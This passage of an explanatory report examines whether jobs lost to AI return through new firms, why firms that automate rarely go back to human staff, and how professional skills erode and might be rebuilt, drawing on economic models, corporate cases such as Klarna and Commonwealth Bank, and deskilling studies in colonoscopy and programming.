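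Economists have not yet traced workers displaced by AI the way Feigenbaum and Gross traced the telephone operators. A comparable study would follow individual bookkeepers or programmers for several years after they left their occupation, record what they did and earned, and compare them with similar people whose employers had not adopted AI. It would also have to include people who never got a first job in the occupation, and record how long people kept any new tasks before AI took them over.

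### New firms and late records

Esposito and Zhang argue that displacement should appear in the statistics years before reinstatement does, so even a healthy fallback would look bad at first. Both are affiliated with micro1, an AI company, and so have a stake in the idea that AI creates work.

Their argument starts with the spread of the computer. They divided American firms into those that already had employees before 1978 and those that first hired in 1978 or later. By 1998, employment at the older firms had fallen from 67.7 million to 62.0 million. Employment at the newer firms had grown from 2.6 million to 45.7 million, or 42.4 percent of all jobs on company payrolls. These newer jobs were fairly durable. Five years after entering, a typical group of firms still had about 80 percent of its original jobs, even after accounting for jobs lost at firms that had closed.

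These totals are weaker evidence about technology than they appear, because old firms close and new ones replace them in every period, and a new restaurant counts as much as a new software company. The older group also could not gain members. Esposito and Zhang accept that the totals do not show that computers caused the growth.

They therefore compared 84 industries by how closely automation patents matched the work their employees did. Here is how employment differed in an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average, as a percentage of the industry's total employment in 1978:

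| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that existed before 1977 | 5.0 lower | 9.4 lower |
| Firms that entered from 1977 on | 0.8 higher | 5.9 higher |

The losses at existing firms came first, and new firms made up for some of them later. The early losses are statistically clear, although 1982 was also a recession year. The standard error of the later gains is 7.2 points, which is larger than the estimate, so new firms in exposed industries may have added nothing extra. Even if the estimate is correct, new firms had replaced less than two-thirds of the loss after twenty years.

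Esposito and Zhang's model explains why job losses might come first. A software company can use AI to answer each support request with less human time. It cannot quickly find more customers, so it needs fewer hours of work. Someone else might use AI to write a new program in a few weeks, but has to test it, get approvals and win customers before hiring staff.

In the simulations, AI becomes 50 percent more efficient in its use of compute, and one part of the effort needed to start a project falls by 25 percent. What happens to paid hours of work depends mostly on how quickly AI improves and how quickly existing firms can expand:

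| AI's efficiency improves | Existing firms expand | Largest fall in hours | Hours recover after | Hours after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Slowly | 4.6 percent | 3 years | 0.3 percent higher |
| Over seven years | Slowly | 0.23 percent | 7 years | 0.3 percent higher |
| At once | At once | 0.07 percent | 4 years | 0.3 percent higher |

Esposito and Zhang think the second row is closest to what has happened. The recovery is not guaranteed even in the model. If higher incomes lead people to choose more leisure than the main version assumes, hours are still about half a percent lower after 15 years.

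The model also assumes much of what is in dispute about the fallback. In it, AI can do the same share of the work on new products as on old ones, so new products always need people, and AI improves by 50 percent and then stops. If AI kept improving until it could do nearly all the work on a new product, new firms would no longer bring the hours back. The small dip shows how a working fallback could be hard to see, but it is not evidence that the fallback will work.

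Esposito and Zhang then looked for the same sequence in the AI era, using government data on job gains and losses in 72 industries. Between the end of 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, existing workplaces had a net loss of jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, while newly opened workplaces added 16.2 percent. That much turnover is normal. If AI were causing it, industries with more exposed workers should have had larger losses, larger gains or both.

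An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average lost 1.1 points more at existing workplaces and gained 0.2 points more at new ones. Both estimates have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so either difference could easily be zero. But the data are evidence against a sudden shock like the one in the first row, which would have reduced hours by nearly 5 percent within a year.

A dip of 0.23 percent would be too small to see in these figures, so the result is consistent with the model. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that it is equally consistent with AI having no effect on payrolls. They expect an effect to appear first in the hiring of beginners within exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one there, which favours some effect over none. But a failing fallback would probably begin in the same place, so the hiring gap doesn't show whether the missing jobs will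 return in another form.

One study that Esposito and Zhang cite found that firm creation rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI helps most with starting a business. Another found about 20 percent more start-ups in industries more exposed to AI, along with higher employment and wages. The new firms were smaller than usual, though, and a start-up that stays at three people because AI does the rest of the work does little to replace lost jobs.

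Esposito and Zhang propose dividing the paid hours in new activities by the paid hours that automation has displaced. A ratio above one would mean that new work uses more labour than automation removes. In a rough version for 1990 to 2018, they estimated that new job titles accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers in 2018. The ratio is 1.09 if losses include every occupation that grew more slowly than total employment, and 2.92 if they include only occupations that shrank. Neither ratio separates automation from other causes of decline.

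Delays in recording new work would distort such a ratio further. If new work took an average of one to three years to show up in the statistics, the model's 0.23 percent dip would look like a dip of 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and the recovery could appear almost five years late. A government that relied on those statistics might decide that the fallback had failed when it was working. But waiting for better figures would delay the government's response by almost five years if the fallback really had failed.

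These studies provide evidence about whether new work is appearing for people displaced by AI, but little evidence about whether a country could undo the change. If employers regretted hiring so few young programmers, the 19 percent gap might close within a few years, or they might find that too few people had learned to program. Today's employment figures would be the same in either case. Better evidence would come from firms that replaced staff with AI and then tried to hire people again.

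## Why firms that automate may not return to human staff

The simplest reason for a firm to stay automated is that AI costs less than staff and keeps getting cheaper. The irreversibility result in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* assumes that AI never becomes more expensive. If AI came to cost more than people, a firm that could switch freely would go back to human staff. The paper includes in the cost of AI the risks of unreliable output, breaches of the law and damage to the firm's reputation, so the result depends on whether this full cost can rise.

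In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running AI that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a firm automated when AI was 10 percent cheaper than its staff, and its whole AI bill then fell at that rate, AI would cost about 7 percent as much as the staff a year later.

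A firm's bill may fall much less, or even rise, because firms move to newer, more expensive models or have AI make many attempts at each job. A supplier could also raise its prices once its customers had dismissed their staff, though customers could then try another supplier.

Cheaper computing does not by itself reduce what firms pay for AI mistakes. Ivanova (2025) recounts in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* how an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's actions, but it still had to give the customer $880.

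Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year, and the AI that could replace her costs $20,000 to run and $50,000 in expected mistakes. If running costs fell 13-fold, the AI's total cost would drop from $70,000 to about $51,500. If new liability rules then doubled the cost of mistakes, the total would rise to about $101,500, and the employee would be slightly cheaper. AI that makes fewer mistakes would lower the cost of mistakes again, but a court ruling can raise it suddenly.

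Outages are less likely to make firms rehire people. A failure at one AI supplier can stop all of a firm's work at once, whereas employees rarely all fall ill on the same day. But a firm that needs cover for a few days a year would probably pay for a second AI supplier before it paid for standby staff. Falling costs therefore give firms a strong reason to stay automated where mistakes cost little, and a weaker one where a mistake can lead to a lawsuit.

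### The cost of switching back

Firms have to pay to switch in either direction. To automate, they may have to pay for new software and severance. To go back, they have to recruit and train people, and put up with poor work while the new team learns.

Suppose automating costs a firm 50 once, rebuilding the team costs 80 once, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Borrowing 50 costs 5 a year, so the firm automates only if AI saves more than 5 a year. Borrowing 80 costs 8 a year, so it returns to people only if they would save more than 8 a year. What the firm does at any moment then depends on what it did before:

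| Yearly advantage | A firm that has staff | A firm that has automated |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves 6 | Automates | Stays automated |
| AI saves 3 | Keeps its staff | Stays automated |
| People save 6 | Keeps its staff | Stays automated |
| People save 9 | Keeps its staff | Rehires |

In the middle two rows, two firms facing identical prices make opposite choices, and both choose correctly, which is an example of hysteresis. If AI suppliers sold their services at a loss for a few years and then raised their prices, many firms would stay automated even though they would never have automated at the new prices.

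The economist Avinash Dixit showed in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) that uncertainty makes firms even slower to switch. Suppose an automated firm can rehire staff for 80, which would now save it 9 a year. Next year the saving will either rise to 15 or fall to 3, with equal chances, and then stay there. At 10 percent interest, a saving of 9 a year is worth 90 today, so rehiring now brings an average gain of 10. If the firm waits a year, it can rehire only if the saving has risen to 15, which is worth 150 and brings a gain of 70. A 50 percent chance of gaining 70 in a year is worth about 32 today, more than the 10 from rehiring now, so the firm should wait.

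With the same uncertainty, a move of 6 up or down, the firm should rehire only when people would save more than 13 a year instead of 8, and automate only when AI would save more than 10 a year instead of 5. Uncertainty about AI therefore makes firms slower to replace people, but also slower to bring back those they have already replaced.

New firms could bring people back sooner. A new firm has to pay to set up either a human team or automation, and the team costs only 30 more. In a growing market with room for newcomers, it would choose people if they saved more than 3 a year, long before an established rival would rehire.

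Rebuilding a team can also become more expensive over time. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* predicts that AI will let firms remove layers of managers, and a rebuilt team might need those layers again. A firm that trains new staff may also lose them to a competitor that did not pay for the training. *From Automation to Augmentation* gives this as one reason firms invest too little in designing work around people. If the skills become scarce, rebuilding will cost every firm more.

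### Why competition keeps firms automated

Even a firm that could rehire cheaply might hesitate if its rivals stayed automated, because it would have to charge more than they did or accept lower profits. Fear of falling behind already drives many firms to adopt new technology. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova describes, 64 percent said this fear led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Only one in four of their AI projects had delivered the expected return.

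*The AI Layoff Trap* describes how competition can make all firms automate more than is good for them. Suppose ten identical firms pay 100 for each job, which AI could do for 30. A firm that automates a job saves 70. The worker who held it replaces 30 percent of the lost wage, through a new job or benefits, and so loses 70 in income. Workers spend half their income on what these ten firms sell, so the firms together lose 35 in sales. But the firm that cut the job loses only 3.5, because the other nine bear the rest. The proportions for AI's cost, replaced wages and workers' spending come from the paper's own illustration.

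Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so suppose that the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest. Each firm keeps automating until the next job would cost 66.5 to convert, at which point it has automated 66.5 percent of its jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 35 and stop at 35 percent. Each would then earn 6.1 more per original job than before AI arrived, compared with 1.2 more when they decide separately.

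A firm that regretted this could not fix it alone. If it went back to automating 35 percent of its jobs while the other nine firms stayed at 66.5 percent, it would give up much of its saving and would not recover the sales it lost because of their layoffs. It would earn 3.8 less per job than before AI arrived.

This explains why firms might regret automating and still not rehire, but it doesn't show that going back is impossible. The model covers a single period and includes no cost of returning to human staff. If a law made all ten firms cut automation back to 35 percent at once, their profits would rise. The paper calls automation decisions largely irreversible, but it assumes this rather than deriving it.

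Over-automation is worse in industries with many small firms, since each firm bears a smaller part of the sales lost through its own automation. A monopolist bears the whole loss and so has no reason to automate too much. More productive AI also makes over-automation worse in the model. Each firm hopes to use it to take customers from the others, but none gains because they all do the same. Customers would still benefit from lower prices, according to the paper. Lower wages would reduce over-automation but not end it.

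The result depends heavily on what happens to the displaced workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, they would spend more, and firms would automate too little. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign that the model was right. According to the paper, displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this.

### Whether lost wages would start a spiral

*The AI Layoff Trap* assumes that each firm chooses only once how much to automate, so it has no spiral of layoffs and falling spending like the one in CitriniResearch's memo.

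Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds the missing step by assuming that firms adopt AI faster when weak sales squeeze their profits. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how fast firms adopt it and how fast new tasks appear. If new tasks absorb displaced workers quickly enough, the labour share does not fall. If they don't, the share may settle at a lower level, or collapse if AI improves very quickly. Chen calls this a stress test, not a forecast. The scenario is most worrying for an economy that relies on well-paid office workers as customers. In the United States, the top fifth of earners account for between 47 and 65 percent of consumer spending.

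One objection is that the money firms save on wages can still be spent. Owners can spend their higher profits, and if firms cut their prices, customers have more left to spend on other things. *The AI Layoff Trap* considers owners' spending. In the example of the ten firms, owners would have to buy these firms' products with half of the 70 saved to replace the 35 in lost sales. If automating a job saved less than the ten firms lost in sales, owners could not make up the loss even by spending the whole saving on the firms' products.

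But a country can avoid a spiral even if the firms' owners don't shop at the same ten firms. If they build data centres or houses instead, construction firms and their workers receive the money. A national spiral would happen only if a large part of the savings sat idle. This could happen for a while if anxious households and investors held on to their cash, but governments and central banks have ways to raise spending in a slump. The objection is weaker for a single town, where lost wages may turn into profits that people spend elsewhere.

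### The reverse big push

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model a local economy of this kind. The title refers to an older theory about poor countries, in which a modern factory may fail if it opens alone but succeed if many open together, because each factory's workers buy the others' products. Banerjee and Wang ask whether automation could reverse this process.

In the model, each firm either keeps a full team that works with AI or automates part of the team. A firm has to pay its team even when it has few customers, while it pays for AI only when using it. But a full team earns the firm more from each customer, for example by tailoring the work or checking it more carefully.

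Suppose a full team costs 100 a year. When every firm keeps its team, each has a market of 200, of which 50 comes from local wages and 150 from elsewhere. For every 100 of market, a firm with a full team earns 30 more, before paying wages, than an automated firm does. AI can replace 55 percent of a team, and wages are fixed. A firm's best choice then depends on the others:

| What the other firms do | Size of market | Extra earnings from a full team | Wages saved by automating | Best choice |
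|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | 200 | 60 | 55 | Keep the team |
| Automate | 172.5 | 51.75 | 55 | Automate |

With these numbers, either situation can last when AI replaces between 52 and 60 percent of a team. No firm wants to automate while every firm has a team, and once all have automated, none wants to be the first to rehire because the town no longer has enough customers to support a full team. Below 52 percent, a firm is better off keeping its team whatever the others do, and above 60 percent it is better off automating.

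The tipping point in this example is 39 percent. If more firms than that have full teams, the rest do better by rehiring, and if fewer do, the rest do better by automating. A small improvement in AI can move this point a long way. If a full team's advantage fell from 30 to 29 for every 100 of market, the tipping point would rise to 62 percent. A town where half the firms had full teams, which had been returning to human staff, would then start to automate and would continue even if AI never improved again.

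Falling wages weaken the trap. When firms automate, workers compete for fewer jobs and a team becomes cheaper to hire, although lower wages reduce local spending. A firm in the automated town would profit from rehiring if wages fell by about 7 percent. The trap therefore lasts only if wages hardly fall, perhaps because workers would rather move away than accept lower pay. It is also weaker if displaced workers quickly find other jobs in the town.

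Banerjee and Wang's main illustration, based partly on figures for American professional services, gives a much narrower range, with both outcomes possible only when AI replaces between 36 and 39 percent of a team. If wages fall moderately as jobs disappear, the range shrinks to between 38 and 39 percent. They stress that these ranges are not estimates, because they chose the earnings advantage of a full team with economy-wide profit margins in mind rather than by comparing automated firms with staffed ones. Such a narrow range suggests that most towns would be outside it at any given time, although a town where AI replaced more of each team every year would eventually pass through it.

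Expectations can make the trap more likely. Firms reorganise only now and then, so they have to guess what other firms will do in the meantime. In the example with fixed wages, suppose each firm can reorganise about once every ten years, discounts the future at 10 percent a year and can switch for free. If between 9 and 59 percent of firms have full teams, the town can move towards either automation or full teams, depending on what firms expect. Firms that expect others to automate also expect to lose customers, so they automate too and their expectation comes true. Expecting others to rehire is self-fulfilling in the same way.

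Some business leaders are encouraging the pessimistic belief that most other companies will automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites Jack Dorsey, who cut nearly half of the 10,000 staff at the payments company Block in February 2026. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If enough executives believed him, they might automate even where their companies would together have earned more by keeping their staff.

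Switching costs make such beliefs matter less, because when switching is expensive, firms tend to stay as they are instead of following one another. In the same example, if automating and later rehiring together cost a firm more than about 28 percent of a year's payroll for a full team, each starting point leads the town to only one outcome.

Both models describe firms that automate and regret it, but they differ on how hard the damage is to repair. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, every firm gains by breaking an agreement to limit automation. In Banerjee and Wang's town, firms that rehired at about the same time would have no reason to automate again, so temporary help might be enough to start the rehiring. This no longer holds once AI can replace so much of a team that firms do better by automating even in a thriving town.

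### Firms that went back

The best-known firm to reverse course is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In early 2024 it introduced a customer-service chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* reports that by February, Klarna claimed the bot was handling 75 percent of customer chats. Klarna also said the bot did the work of 700 agents, and in December it announced that it had hired nobody for a year.

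In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which had led to "lower quality". He promised customers that they could always reach a person, and Klarna began recruiting.

The terms Ivanova describes make this look much less like a return to the old way of working. At that point Klarna had taken on two freelancers, who chose their own hours and could work from anywhere in Sweden. Their pay started at 400 kronor, about $41. Klarna hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic users of its own service. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* adds that the company meant these freelancers to eventually replace its outsourced agents, so some of the new work would be taken from other people, not from AI. Klarna still did not replace employees who left other parts of the company.

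Klarna also kept automating. According to Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call later in 2025 that the AI agent was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, puts Klarna's workforce at under 3,000, down from more than 7,000 in 2022, though Computer Weekly gives a starting figure of about 5,500. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without any layoffs, because about 20 percent leave each year. At that rate, Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it replaced nobody, so his forecast leaves room for some hiring. He thinks people will remain vital in jobs that depend on relationships with large retailers.

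Klarna found work for people that its chatbot did not cover, and it could start staffing that work cheaply. The case is evidence that firms can rehire, and that a firm may regret part of its automation without wanting to undo the rest.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its AI-driven job cuts because of outside pressure. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff disagreed. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the Finance Sector Union says calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

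The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank backed down. The bank admitted that "the roles were not redundant" and apologised to the staff, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave voluntarily, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

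This was closer to a cancelled job cut than a rehiring. The bank changed its mind within weeks and could offer the same people their existing jobs, so it did not have to rebuild a team. The bank admitted a mistake about the jobs, not the voice bot, and it has continued to prepare its staff for AI. In February 2026 Commonwealth Bank (2026) announced a three-year, A$90 million programme to help employees learn new skills and find other roles in the bank. The staff also had a union that could dispute the bank's figures and a tribunal that would hear the dispute. Workers without either might have lost their jobs before anyone discovered the mistake.

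McDonald's gave up more completely, ending its trial of an AI system for drive-through orders after three years, Ivanova reports. The system had tried to add bacon to an ice cream and given one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Going back was presumably easy, since the restaurants still employed people who could take orders.

Press reports in 2026 described a wider return to human staff, but they are weak evidence of one. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (November 2026) names Klarna and the carmaker Ford, but it appeared nine months after Klarna's chief executive predicted that his workforce would shrink by a third. *AI Layoffs Backfire* (Puri, 2026) describes companies paying more to rehire workers they had dismissed. If this is common, it suggests that rebuilding a team is expensive. Klarna, however, looked for freelancers who would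 work flexible hours and did not have to bid for its old staff.

A useful survey of rehiring would compare the number of people rehired with the number cut, and record whether those rehired were employees or contractors, which country they worked in and what they were paid. If it recorded only whether a firm had rehired anyone, Klarna's two freelancers would count as a reversal. Researchers would also need to check a year later whether the people rehired still had their jobs, and to include firms that automated without trouble, since journalists have little reason to write about them.

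Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank returned to human staff soon after automating, and did so in customer service, which new recruits can learn fairly quickly. Klarna began rehiring little more than a year after it introduced its chatbot, when plenty of people still had customer service experience. An accounting firm that had used AI for fifteen years might be just as willing to pay for human staff but find that hardly anyone had the experience to do the work.

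## How human skills are lost and what it takes to rebuild them

An accounting firm that tried to return to human staff after fifteen years with AI might struggle for three reasons. Accountants who once did the work might have forgotten how. Young people might never have learned it, because no firm hired beginners. And knowledge of how the staff worked together might be lost, even if each of them remembered their own part. The difficulty of going back depends on which of these losses has occurred, because experienced people can probably refresh their skills much faster than a country can train a new generation of accountants.

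### When experienced workers stop practising

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI to flag possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

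A six-point drop in three months would be alarming if AI had caused it, but the clinics' work changed in other ways too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The doctors may have been more rushed, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the two periods.

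Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than before they had any AI. Either the AI made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or something other than skill lowered detection whether or not they used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

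A Norwegian trial looked at what happens after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

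| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first period and the last for either group. They suggest the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. But the less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss, and some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last period. The experienced doctors, who are most comparable to the Polish doctors, got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

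Neither study tests what would happen in an office that had handed all its work to AI. The Polish doctors still examined patients without AI every week, and the Norwegian doctors used AI for months rather than decades.

Experienced people can also learn something new less well when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library (a set of ready-made code) they had not used before. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the developers had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI users averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI users did not finish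 the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Developers who had it write the code and then worked to understand the result scored 86 percent, while the lowest-scoring group averaged 24 percent. These groups were tiny, with about 26 people split across six patterns of use. People also chose their own pattern, so the best scorers may have been the most curious. InfoQ (2026) notes that the quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it does not show what people remembered a month later. It also reports a programmer's objection that the experiment tested learning an unfamiliar library, not programming ability in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experts forget, but it is more relevant to beginners, because most of the job is unfamiliar to them.

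### When firms do not hire beginners

Employers have already cut back on hiring young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. If this continued, it could do more lasting damage than rusty skills, because much of what professionals know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully write it down. A junior banker can learn from a manual how to fill in a financial model, but learns when to distrust it by working next to someone who knows. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study of a large American company which found that younger engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues.

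Ide models an economy in which each person is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and end up with that expert's level of skill. Each expert needs several novices, so there are too few for every expert, and only the best experts get any. If there are twelve novices and each expert needs four, the three best experts train the whole next generation.

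AI that does some of the routine work might reduce this to three novices per expert. The fourth-best expert can then start a business too, and output rises at once. But three of the twelve novices now learn from a less skilled expert than they would have otherwise, and they later pass on what they learned. The number of entry-level jobs in the country stays the same, so employment figures would not show the problem.

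How much growth slows depends on how unequal experts' skills are. In an invented example, everyone in the top quarter of experts has at least twice the skill of the weakest expert, and everyone in the top third has at least 1.73 times as much. If only the top quarter train novices, the minimum level of skill doubles each generation. If the top third do, it rises by 73 percent. With thirty years to a generation, widening the group of trainers from the top quarter to the top third cuts growth from about 2.3 percent a year to just under 1.9 percent, which leaves minimum skill 13 percent lower after one generation.

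If the country then gave up the AI, novices would go back to the best experts and growth would recover, but the 13 percent would stay lost. AI could instead speed up growth if it saves experts so much time that each can supervise more novices, because the best experts would then train more people than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, though there are no data yet on which mentors young workers end up with.

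Novices find it difficult to pay for a better mentor, even when they would benefit from one. Garicano and another economist, Luis Rayo, have studied why and, according to Ide, have extended their work to whether apprenticeships remain viable with AI. Beginners mostly exchange their labour for training. A junior lawyer's routine work might be worth $90,000 a year to her firm, while the time senior lawyers spend training her costs $40,000, so the firm can pay her up to $50,000. If AI can do the same work for $30,000, her work is worth no more than that, and the firm would lose $10,000 a year even if she worked for nothing.

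A trainee lawyer might gladly pay a firm $10,000 a year to teach her, because the training would raise her earnings for decades. But she has no savings, and a bank cannot repossess what she learns if she fails to repay a loan. The apprenticeship therefore disappears even though it is worth more than it costs. A government could lend her the money, as many do for university fees, so public policy could remove this obstacle fairly cheaply while there are still senior lawyers to learn from.

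To illustrate how long rebuilding a skill might take, suppose a profession has 40,000 members who each work for forty years, so 1,000 join and 1,000 retire each year. A beginner needs five years with one teacher, and newly qualified members can teach immediately.

If hiring stopped for fifteen years, 25,000 members would remain, and 20,000 of them would be more than five years from retirement. If each of those 20,000 trained one pupil, the profession would be back to full size in five years. If hiring stopped for thirty years, only 10,000 would remain, and half of them would retire too soon to finish training anyone. The profession would then need about twenty years to recover. After forty years without hiring, no one would be left to train new members.

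This example is more extreme than anything in the data, where employers have hired fewer beginners but haven't stopped hiring them. A profession that kept hiring 800 people a year instead of 1,000 would eventually shrink by a fifth, but it would never run out of experienced people to teach beginners.

### When organisations forget

Companies can lose knowledge even while they keep doing the work. The economist Lanier Benkard measured this in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of Lockheed's TriStar airliner. Workers needed fewer hours to build each plane as they gained experience, but the hours went back up when Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost roughly 40 percent of its accumulated experience each year and had to keep building planes to replace it.

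If a firm stopped work altogether and forgot at that rate, it would have about 8 percent of its experience left after five years and almost none after fifteen. An office might forget more slowly than an aircraft factory because it writes down more of its procedures. A firm that lost all its experience could still start again. Lockheed had never built a TriStar before its first one, which took many more hours than later ones. A firm returning to human staff would face a similar period of slow, expensive work.

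A case from accounting is closer to what AI might do. Information systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The software did not use AI, and the study covered one group of accountants, but it involved years of reliance instead of months.

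Firms may not notice a loss of skill while the technology works. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper, models people who judge the risk of AI failure by how often they have seen it fail. In the model, each year without a failure makes them feel safer and rely on AI more, while their ability to cope without it declines. When a failure does come, people under pressure to keep up their output fix it with more AI, because rebuilding the skill would take too long. A firm in this position never tests whether it could go back to working without AI.

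### Battu's point of no return

Battu's model of hysteresis sets out when such losses would persist even after people stopped using AI. It follows adaptive capacity, meaning the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and find new ways of working. People build this capacity by exploring (trying things out, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes), and it decays when they stop. Battu writes the rate of change of capacity, z, as

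ηs·z^γ·(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)·z

Capacity and the amount of exploration, s, both run from 0 to 1. The first term is rebuilding and the second is decay. η sets how fast capacity rebuilds, ρ sets how fast it decays, and γ sets how much rebuilding depends on remaining capacity. When capacity is low and γ is 2, a team with half the capacity rebuilds only about a quarter as much from the same exploration. Battu argues that rebuilding depends on remaining capacity because learning draws on mentors, established routines and prior competence, which become scarce together.

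In Battu's main illustration, η is 4, ρ is 1, γ is 2 and people without AI explore at a level of 0.85. Rebuilding and decay then balance at two levels of capacity, about 0.95 and about 0.05. The higher level is the healthy state, and a team returns to it after a small disturbance. The lower level is the point of no return. At a capacity of 0.10, rebuilding adds 0.031 and decay removes 0.015, so the team recovers. At 0.04, rebuilding adds 0.0052 and decay removes 0.0060, so capacity keeps falling even though nobody uses AI anymore.

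Full use of AI cuts exploration from 0.85 to 0.25 in this illustration. Below 0.5 there is no healthy state at all, and capacity drifts towards zero for as long as people use the AI. How quickly this happens depends on how long a unit of time is, which the model leaves open. If capacity would halve every year without any exploration, the figures work out like this:

| Capacity when the team gives up AI | Years of full AI use before that | What happens afterwards |
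|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.7 | Recovers to 0.90 in 1.8 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 | Recovers to 0.90 in 8.2 years |
| 0.04 | 7.7 | Continues to fall |

With these numbers, a team that gives up AI regains its capacity unless it has already lost about 95 percent of it. A team that had lost 90 percent would still recover without special help, though slowly. This is much milder than the word "hysteresis" suggests.

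But Battu chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data, and other values give a harsher result. If capacity rebuilt a quarter as fast, with η at 1, the healthy state would be 0.77 and the point of no return 0.23. Using AI at less than a tenth of full intensity would then be enough to start a collapse. The model alone therefore can't establish how much skill a real profession could safely lose.

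The point of no return also depends on γ being greater than 1. If γ were exactly 1, full use of AI would lower capacity to 0.25, and giving up AI would restore capacity to 0.96 from any starting point above zero. The profession with 40,000 members behaves roughly this way because half as many teachers can train half as many pupils, so it recovers even from a small number of teachers, though slowly. A profession has a point of no return before its last teacher retires only if losing half its teachers reduces training by more than half. That could happen if, for example, the only college closed for lack of students, or if beginners needed to learn from several specialists at once.

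Skills are lost this way only if AI also replaces exploration rather than encouraging it. Suppose a tool offered competing explanations and asked the user to choose between them. If this raised exploration from 0.85 to 0.95, the healthy state would rise to 0.99 and the point of no return would fall to 0.01. The same AI could have either effect depending on how firms set it up, which fits the wide range of quiz scores among the developers Shen and Tamkin studied.

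Battu proposes an experiment that could test this model. Researchers would have some teams rely heavily on AI and then cut back to the same level of use as teams that had never used it much. They would then give every team an unfamiliar problem, because a team with little adaptive capacity can still do its usual work well. If the teams did equally well, only current AI use would matter and the model would be unnecessary. If past heavy users did worse, and retraining closed the gap, that would be evidence for Battu's mechanism.

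### Knowledge that people share

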